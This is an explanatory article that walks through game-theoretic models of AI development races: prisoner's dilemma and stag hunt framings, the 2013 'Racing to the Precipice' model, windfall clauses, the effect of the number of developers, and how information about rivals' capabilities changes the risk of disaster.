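# Game-theoretic models of AI development races: how cooperation and information about rivals change the risk

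## Races, safety and the game theory needed to analyse them

An AI development race is a contest among firms, research teams or states to be first to build a very capable AI system, in which each can gain speed by giving up safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since 2013, and most of the models address roughly the same question: how much safety will developers choose if each gains by finishing first, but a disaster (a catastrophic failure of the technology) would harm everyone, not only the developer who caused it?

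Two pressures push AI developers to move fast even when they share the danger. A developer that slows down may lose the prize to one that does not, and a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls this second pressure the "hazard externality". Among three equal labs, each counts only about a third of the damage its own haste may do, but keeps the whole head start. Whether these pressures lead to disaster or only minor harm depends on the details of the race, which researchers usually analyse with game theory.

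### The trade between safety and speed

Safety work slows AI development because testing takes time and because the people and chips assigned to it cannot work on anything else. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability. The simplest models reduce this trade-off to one number. In the 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will work without disaster if it wins. A higher s means slower progress, and the competitor with the highest score for progress wins.

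Other models follow the race over time using a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month gives about an 11 per cent chance of disaster over a year. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero until the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. A firm races when it develops at full speed and paces when it develops only as fast as the threshold rises.

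Most race models assume that haste is dangerous, but there are arguments against this. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes one argument used by its supporters, that safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Gan's model contains another argument. Some of the danger may come from simply having a powerful system in use, and so build up over time. If that were the only danger, and it were the same at every level of capability, slow development would add risk because people would be exposed to the danger for longer. The assumption seems right for skipping tests, but less obviously right for going fast in general.

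The danger also distinguishes these models from earlier models of races. Around 1980, economists such as Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled patent races to study how the number of competitors affects the speed of invention. Theorists of arms races, such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, studied rival states that arm against each other. The loser of an ordinary patent race loses the prize and whatever it spent, but in an AI race, as Fudenberg and Koh point out when they compare their model with the earlier ones, the research itself endangers all the firms, so one firm's mistake can ruin the rest.

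### Two small games

In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are developers. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do whenever it has a choice, and a payoff is a number that shows how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular strategy of its rival. A dominant strategy is the best reply to every strategy the rival could choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. No player can gain by changing its strategy alone, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

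The table below shows the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with the moves renamed. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both held back. Talking beforehand would not help, because a developer that had promised to hold back would still gain 1 by racing, whether or not its rival kept the same promise.

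Now change one payoff. Let a developer who races against a restrained rival get 1 instead of 3. (The number appears twice in the table because the two players are alike.)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The best reply to restraint is now restraint, but the best reply to racing is still racing. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, and both players prefer joint restraint. The obstacle to reaching it is their doubt about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines both games by four payoffs: T (the "temptation") for racing alone, R for joint restraint, P for joint racing and S for holding back alone. The game is a prisoner's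 dilemma when T > R > P > S, and a stag hunt when R exceeds both T and P, which both exceed S.

How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. In the second table, holding back is worth 2p to A on average and racing is worth 1, so A should hold back if p is above one half. If the temptation had come down only from 3 to 1.9, the game would still be a stag hunt by definition, but A would have to be about 91 per cent sure that B would hold back. A developer in a game that is only just a stag hunt will therefore behave much like one in a prisoner's dilemma, unless it has very good grounds for trust.

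In a full model, one assumption usually changes several payoffs at once. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each pause, with no risk of disaster, or race, with a 15 per cent risk if the racer wins. Take two equally capable states, a prize worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and the paper's low setting of technological uncertainty. By their formula, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If a disaster is as bad for each state as a safe win is good, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.57, against 0.50 for a joint pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster is three times as bad, the payoff from racing alone falls to 0.33 while the joint pause stays at 0.50. Racing is still the best reply to a racer in both cases, so changing only how bad the players think a disaster would be has turned the game into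 a stag hunt. Which of the two games the real race resembles is disputed.

### Unknown rivals and empty threats

In the tables, both developers know all the payoffs. Real developers often do not know how capable their rivals are. Games with this kind of uncertainty can be analysed using the Bayesian equilibrium, which grew out of work by the economist John Harsanyi in the 1960s. Each player has a randomly drawn private characteristic, such as its capability, and the other players know only the probability of each possible value. A strategy is then a rule that gives a choice for each value, such as how much safety to choose if capability is low and how much if it is high. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player's rule gives it the highest average payoff, given those probabilities and the other players' rules.

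When players move one after another, they may make threats they would not carry out. Suppose A announces that it will race flat out if B ever starts to. If a race between them would very likely end in disaster, and A would rather lose to B than be ruined along with it, A will not carry out the threat, and B can ignore it. A Nash equilibrium can still rest on such a threat, because a plan can be a best reply even if the player would not follow it in situations that never arise. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point the game could reach. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for 1994, when Selten, Harsanyi and Nash shared the economics prize, praised him for excluding "empty threats and promises". If a developer promises to stop once its rival has stopped, the promise is credible only if the developer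 would still want to stop after watching the rival do so.

Repetition can make a threat credible even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers play the game in the first table repeatedly, each can hold back until the other races, then race in every later round. Cheating then gains a developer 1 once (3 instead of 2) and loses it 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). If a developer values each round at a fraction d of the one before, holding back is at least as good as cheating when d is at least one half. But if everyone knows which round is the last, both will race in that round whatever happened earlier. The threat therefore can't deter racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An AI race may be closer to this second case, because there may be no later round in which to punish anybody if the first to finish gains a lasting advantage or a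 disaster ends the game.

### What "cooperation" can mean

In writing on the prisoner's dilemma, "to cooperate" often just means to make the move called holding back in the tables above. In work on AI races, the word has at least three meanings, and evidence for one kind of cooperation is not evidence for the others.

Cooperation can mean that developers care less about who wins. Race models represent this with enmity, e, which is how much a player loses when a rival succeeds first, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Lower enmity changes the payoffs. In the stag hunt above, a developer who holds back alone might get 1.5 instead of 0 because it would be fairly content to see its rival succeed. Holding back would then beat racing whatever the rival does (2 against 1, or 1.5 against 1), so the developers would not need trust, promises or inspections.

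Cooperation can also mean merging. When two developers merge, the contest between them ends and the new owner takes into account the danger to both. If there were three firms at the start, a merger of two still leaves a race. A merger also doesn't guarantee caution. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out what a firm would do if its rival never advanced. The firm is then effectively a monopolist, but it keeps developing as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the hazard rate. It stops earlier than a firm under competition might, but still accepts some risk.

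Cooperation can also mean that developers stay separate and want to win as much as before, but each holds back on condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such conditional restraint differs from one developer's pledge to slow down whatever the others do. In Gan's model, when a single lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and risk falls by less than it would under a rule binding every lab.

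Developers can make their restraint conditional only if they can tell what the others are doing and respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets the parties check whether someone is keeping to an agreement, from the further step of enforcement, which penalises breaking it. In the tables, a penalty lowers T and, if large enough, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Verification lets the players see which column they are in without changing the payoffs.

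### What developers can learn about each other

"Transparency", like "cooperation", is an ambiguous term. It can refer to capability information, which tells a developer how advanced a rival is and can come from test results, for instance. The one-shot models have three levels of capability information: no information, where players know nobody's capability, not even their own; private information, where each player knows only its own; and public information, where all players know everyone's.

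Conduct information is information about what a rival developer is doing, especially whether it is racing, slowing down or stopped. One example would be a record of how much computing power a lab devotes to safety. Timing matters, and *Racing to Ruin* includes a detection lag, the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

A training method or a finished model gives a rival new capabilities, whereas a test score only shows it where it stands. Gan distinguishes such usable technology from information about the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Monitoring how much computing power goes to safety does not have this effect, because it does not make those findings public.

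A single disclosure can convey more than one kind of information. Two measurements of a rival's capability, taken a few months apart, also reveal a lot about its conduct. A lab that releases a model for anyone to download shows how advanced it is and shares its technology. Inspectors who come only to check that a data centre is idle may see things its owner wants to keep from a competitor, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such leaks among the central obstacles to verifying any agreement on AI.

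## The case that rivalry causes the danger and cooperation reduces it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute technical report that became a journal article in 2016, gives the simplest argument that rivalry itself causes the danger. Every team in its model wants the technology to work safely, but they run large risks anyway because each can win more often by being a little less careful than the rest.

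### The 2013 model

The model has n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI apart from any speed it gains by cutting safety. Each team's c is drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team finishes.

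A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, is the same for all teams.

The capability range, µ, sets how much a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops every precaution will beat any team that keeps them all, however skilled the other is. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference in skill.

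In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. The assumption fits less well now that developers can compare their systems on public tests.

Since the teams know nothing that distinguishes them from one another, suppose they all choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

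- **The gain.** The team now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. The chance of such a race is ε/µ, whatever the number of rivals. Winning one instead of losing it is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s either way, and a working AI is worth 1 if it is the team's own and 1 − e if it is a rival's. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
- **The cost.** With probability 1/n the team was going to win anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The cost is ε/n.

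The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more and the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams start at 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.45. A team that drops to 0.8 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to 0.476, so both teams have a reason to drop. They stop at 0.5, because a further drop to 0.4 would again raise the chance of winning to 59.5 per cent, but winning would be so unsafe that the payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. Each team ends up with a payoff of 0.25, though both would have had 0.5 if they had stayed fully safe.

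With five teams and the same µ and e, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and e = 0.5, s is 1 and the risk is zero.

### What lowers the risk

Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either one reduces the danger by the same amount, but for different reasons. Lower enmity reduces what a team gains by overtaking a rival. With fewer teams, each team is more likely to win, so its own carelessness is more likely to affect the outcome. A team with one chance in five of winning expects another team's safety level to decide the outcome four times out of five, so it risks little by lowering its own.

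Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. By their formula, a small drop in enmity reduces the risk less when more teams are racing. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.75 with µ = 1, the risk drops from 50 to 33 per cent with two teams, but only from 80 to 73 per cent with five. Two teams reach full safety once e falls to 0.5, while five teams need it to fall to 0.2.

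The third quantity in the formula is µ. For two teams with e = 1, the risk is zero when µ is 2 and 75 per cent when µ is 0.5. As µ approaches 0, the teams give up all precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that µ depends mostly on the technology, which leaves little to do except steer research towards approaches where skipping precautions saves little time. But *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that µ is the ratio of the difficulty of building the AI to the difficulty of making it safe. Research that makes safety easier therefore raises µ, and would lower the risk even if the rivals disliked each other as much as before.

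### Sharing the winnings

In the model, enmity is the gap between what a team gets by winning and what it gets when a rival wins. A contract can narrow that gap. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 model.

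Suppose that the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The teams may not value those causes as highly as their own profits, so the donation has an enmity of its own, d, running from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If its AI works, the winner gets (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d), or 1 − τd. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). The gap between them has shrunk from e to (1 − τ)e. Measured against what the winner now gets, the teams behave as they would with no clause and a lower enmity of

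e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1, e = 1 and d = 0.4, and the winner gives away half the prize. The effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, the safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44. If the teams pledge 62.5 per cent of the prize, the risk disappears. But the clause works only if the teams care about the causes that receive the money. If they don't care at all (d = 1), it changes nothing.

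Firms gain most from signing the pledge when the race is most dangerous, because there is more risk to remove. The pledge can be written to take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone.

The main weakness of the windfall clause is that the winner might not pay. A firm with profits on this scale might also be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* partly answers this worry. It finds that firms which learn each other's capabilities after signing would usually still prefer the clause to no clause. But under its equations, a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway only loses money by staying in. The argument also applies only to firms that are still racing. Once a firm has won, its safety level is settled, so the clause only costs it money. The paper correctly argues that firms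 have a strong incentive to make the promise credible, but it doesn't show how they could.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

In the 2013 model, some team always builds AI, which either works or causes a disaster, so the model can't be used to tell whether the teams would prefer that nobody built it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study that question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI.

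If more firms share a fixed amount of industry resources, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to cause disaster. This agrees with the 2013 model, but the mechanism is different because here people and chips move from safety work to speed.

The model also has a critical number of firms, beyond which a firm can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. The risk is then so high that AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms keep racing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 5 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 10 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10, or −1, so every firm would rather that AGI did not exist. But if a rival wins, a firm faces the same risk with no prize, which is worth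 −4. If somebody will build AGI anyway, each firm is therefore better off by 3 if it wins. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's three designers, described the firms' reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe from AI while spending billions to build it. It would also explain why they might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. But an executive who expected to profit from AGI and only wanted to sound responsible could say and do the same things, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical size.

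Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Limits on chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda's suggestion to UChicago Harris was to limit the number of competitors, then support those that remain so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

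A firm can also make the race safer alone, if it can convincingly commit itself to caution. Its competitors then slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The 2013 model gives the same result. If one of the two teams that each chose s = 0.5 binds itself to 0.8, the other now does best at about 0.69, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 27 per cent. The committed team's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 and its rival's rises to 0.42. As in Gan's model, the rival gains more while raising its own caution by less. But the rival needs some reason to believe the commitment, because once it has moved to 0.69, the committed team could get 0.35 by secretly dropping to about 0.61.

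### Whether to have fewer developers

If more firms make the race worse, merging them should help, and Armstrong and colleagues called mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, with µ = 1 and e = 1, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. They also found an exception, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. But a year before his 2026 model with Dziuda, Mattias Polborn reached a different result about the number of competitors.

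*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point, the same for everyone, they cause a catastrophe. One player passing that point is enough, whether or not that player wins. If nobody does, the players compete with what they have built, and the stronger technology is more likely to win. Its advantage depends on decisiveness, m, which is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. A technology 10 per cent stronger than a single rival's wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 3 and 95 per cent of the time when m is 30.

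The table compares the risk of disaster in the two models. The 2013 column uses µ = 1 and e = 1. The 2025 column uses Polborn's worked example with m = 30 and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. That column shows the safest equilibrium, because everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too.

| Developers | Risk in the 2013 model | Risk in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
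| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 21% |

In both models a lone developer is safe and the second one creates the danger. Adding more developers then raises the danger in the 2013 model and lowers it in Polborn's. In the 2013 model a careless team that loses harms nobody, so the more rivals a team has, the less its carelessness is likely to hurt it. In Polborn's model a careless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses, and its own death is equally bad for it however many others die, so this risk hardly changes with the number of players. But the gain from carelessness shrinks as players are added, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

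On this point Polborn's assumption looks closer to the present, since several developers have powerful systems in use at once and any of those systems could do harm. But the model also assumes that the point of catastrophe is the same for everyone, so ten developers with equally loose restrictions are no more dangerous than one. If developers make separate mistakes, the number of developers does affect the risk. Ten developers that each ran an independent 5 per cent risk would together run a risk of about 40 per cent. The models therefore give a fairly good argument for ending the rivalry altogether, but a much weaker one for reducing the number of developers from five to two.

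Ending the rivalry altogether would concentrate control over AI. People object to mergers in any industry because they raise prices and protect established firms from newcomers, and a policy of limiting the number of AI developers and then supporting those that remain would benefit those developers in particular. A graver worry with AI is that whoever controlled systems that could do most human work might gain a degree of economic and political power that nobody else could check. The race models do not include this harm. In the 2013 model, a safe AI would be a success even if it put one team in charge of everything. A monopoly does not guarantee safety either, as the single firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model shows.

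Concentration can even raise the risk of disaster in the 2013 model. Suppose five firms would mostly tolerate each other's success, with e = 0.3 and µ = 1. The risk is 33 per cent. If they merge into two national champions, each of which would regard the other's victory as a disaster, e rises to 1 and the risk rises to 50 per cent, even though there are fewer teams. Enmity and the number of teams are separate parameters in the model, but a merger could easily change both.

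Developers can also get much of the benefit of a merger without merging. Five teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 face a risk of 80 per cent. If they stay separate but sign a windfall clause that commits the winner to giving away five-sevenths of the prize, with d = 0.4 as before, the risk falls to 50 per cent, the same as if they had merged into two teams. The clause also spreads the money more widely than a merger would, though the winner would still control the technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest another alternative, a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a developer, but it could lower the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

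In Polborn's model, all the players end up with equally loose restrictions, even if some want to win much more than others. A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax without adding to the risk, so it does. That shared level depends only on the player that most wants to win. The 2013 model cannot show this because it gives every team the same enmity. If Polborn is right, four developers that trust each other completely will not make the race any safer while a fifth remains desperate to win.

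### What makes restraint worthwhile

Developers could agree to a minimum standard of safety without merging or sharing profits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examine when companies would find this worthwhile in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). By cooperation they mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that the others will too. The companies still compete over research and products, which helps answer the objection about concentration and may also keep the agreement within antitrust law.

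Their condition uses the four payoffs of the small games described earlier: R for joint restraint, S for holding back alone, T for racing alone and P for joint racing. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: more trust in each other (a higher p), more value from joint restraint (a higher R), a smaller loss from showing restraint while others race (a higher S), a smaller gain from racing while others show restraint (a lower T), and a worse expected outcome if everyone races (a lower P).

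Trust comes first on their list, but in a prisoner's dilemma even complete trust would not make restraint the better choice. In a stag hunt, the other conditions determine how much trust is needed. In the earlier example (R = 2, T = 1, P = 1, S = 0), a developer had to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. If S rises from 0 to 0.5, perhaps because developers mind less when a rival wins, that threshold falls to 33 per cent. It falls by the same amount if P instead drops from 1 to 0.5 because everyone fears the outcome of a race more.

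Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for unsafe products, which lowers T. In 2019 they judged that these pressures were weaker for AI, because buyers could not assess systems that even the developers struggled to explain, and much of the harm would fall on people who had bought nothing. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe.

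They note that the argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage, and they cite research on other industries in which latecomers often did better by learning from the leader's work and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line. If companies are racing to stay ahead year after year, the race is a repeated game, in which cooperation is easier. The 2013 model, which assumes a single winner and a single prize, describes the worst case.

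Some industries police themselves. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties. If that is the reason, voluntary agreements among AI developers would work best if a regulator backed them.

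In 2018, OpenAI made a different sort of promise. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. In the 2013 model, this amounts to merging with the leader near the end of the race, when a close contest would tempt both sides to skimp most on safety. But OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and had the right values, and a company that dreaded a rival's success would be slow to decide that the rival qualified. The promise is therefore most likely to work between developers whose enmity is already low.

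Askell and colleagues recommend several ways to improve the odds of cooperation, including joint research on safety problems, rewards for high standards, and correcting the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They especially emphasize openness. Companies could let in outside visitors, explain their decisions about what to release, and open their systems to scrutiny. If they did this gradually and in step with each other, nobody would have much to gain by cheating at any one stage. This is sensible if the companies learn that their rivals are being careful. But they may also learn how far ahead or behind they are, and in the 2013 model the race is safest when nobody knows that.

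## The case that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is least dangerous when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The danger grows when teams learn their own capability or everyone's. The researchers found this surprising, whereas they found it intuitive that less enmity and fewer teams would make a race safer.

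"Racing to the Precipice" solves its model three times, changing only what the teams know when they choose their safety levels: nothing, their own capability, or every team's capability. Teams that know nothing all choose the same level, µ/(en), where µ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. Teams that know something can adjust their safety levels in response, and on average these adjustments make the winner less safe.

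### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team's strategy is a rule s(x) that gives a safety level for each capability x the team might have. Suppose every team follows the same rule and the most capable team always wins. (If extra capability made a team less likely to win, the team would do better to discard some.) A team with capability x then wins when all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

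As in the no-information case, the rule comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The loss is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The gain is se, the value of winning a race it would have lost, times the chance that the cut changes the winner.

That chance depends on how the rivals behave. A rival that is slightly more capable also chooses slightly more safety, so its lead in score is smaller than its lead in capability. If safety rises by k for each unit of capability, a cut of ε overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, instead of only ε. The chance that the strongest rival lies in that gap is

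ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − k)µⁿ⁻¹).

When gain equals cost, most of the terms cancel and leave se(n − 1) = x(1 − k). A rule of the form s = kx satisfies this if k = 1/(en − e + 1), so

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8, so the weaker a team is, the more risk it takes. People may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. However, those participants could see their position, while a team with private information can only guess at it.

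Strong teams are safer than weak ones, but they also skimp on safety. If µ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same level every team chose when none had any information about capabilities. Because weak teams take more risks, the range of scores is half as wide as it would be if all teams were equally safe. A team can now overtake twice as many rivals with a small cut in safety, so strong teams have to give up some safety to stay in front.

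The winner's capability is µn/(n + 1) on average. If µ is below en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is therefore

1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

For a larger µ, some teams reach full safety and the risk is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

### When every team knows everyone's capability

With public information, the outcome depends on the two most capable teams. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the second team, and suppose that the leader chooses a safety level of s. The laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, whereas if it lets the leader win it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its lead with a safety level of

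s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1, but no higher.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could win by dropping to 0.3, but its payoff would then be 0.3, the same as if it lost. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the laggard could have won with a safety level of almost 0.5, and would have preferred that to the 0.4 it got by losing.

The closer the race, the more dangerous it now is, however capable the teams are. If e = 1, two excellent teams that are 0.1 apart in capability face a 90 per cent risk of disaster, while two mediocre teams that are 0.8 apart face a 20 per cent risk.

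The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so if µ is below e the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is above e, some leads are larger than the leader needs for full safety. The excess does nothing to reduce the risk, which becomes

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

### How much danger the knowledge adds

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
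|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams without this information both choose full safety. If each team knows its own capability, the risk is one in three, and if each also knows the other's, the risk is higher.

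Private information is much safer than public information when µ is large. A team with private information takes risks only if it is weak, and the strongest team wins, so a careless winner is possible only if every team is weak. Doubling µ halves the chance that a given team falls below some fixed level and divides the chance that all n teams do by 2ⁿ, so the risk is proportional to 1/µⁿ. With public information, a careless winner requires only that the top two teams are close in capability, and the chance of this is roughly proportional to 1/µ. For two teams with e = 1, raising µ from 10 to 20 cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent with private information, but only from 9.7 to 4.9 per cent with public information.

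When enmity (e) and µ are both low, public information is safer than private information, as in the row where both are 0.5. This is because lower enmity reduces the risk much less when teams know only their own capability. If µ stays at 0.5 and e falls from 1 to 0.01, the risk with public information falls from 83 to 2 per cent, because the leader can see that its rival has hardly any reason to overtake it. With private information, the risk falls only from 83 to 67 per cent. The teams barely mind who wins, but a team that became much more careful would lose to weaker, more reckless teams.

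How low µ has to be for public information to be the safer of the two depends on the enmity, e. By the formulas for two teams, µ must be below about 1.7 when e is 0.5, and below about 4.1 when e is 0.1.

Knowing capabilities can also weaken remedies that work by lowering enmity. In the earlier example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a promise to give away half the prize cut the risk from 50 to 20 per cent for two teams that knew neither team's capability. With the same µ of 1, the promise cuts the risk from 67 to 49 per cent if capabilities are public, and only from 67 to 59 per cent if each team knows just its own.

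### Why more rivals can be safer

Extra teams sometimes make the race safer in the private-information case, but never in the no-information or public-information cases. The next table compares races with two and five teams, all with e = 0.5.

| Capability range (µ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
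| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

When µ is 6 and information is private, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by three-quarters, even though each team is more inclined to take risks when it has more rivals. With two teams, each skimps on safety if its capability is below 1.5, while with five, each does so if its capability is below 3. But all five teams are half as likely to fall below 3 (one chance in 32) as both of two teams are to fall below 1.5 (one in 16). The best of five weak teams is also likely to be closer to full safety than the better of two, so the average risk when all the teams are weak is one in six instead of one in three.

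With public information, the extra teams have the opposite effect. The more teams there are, the closer the second-best is likely to be to the best. With µ = 6, the average lead shrinks from 2 to 1.

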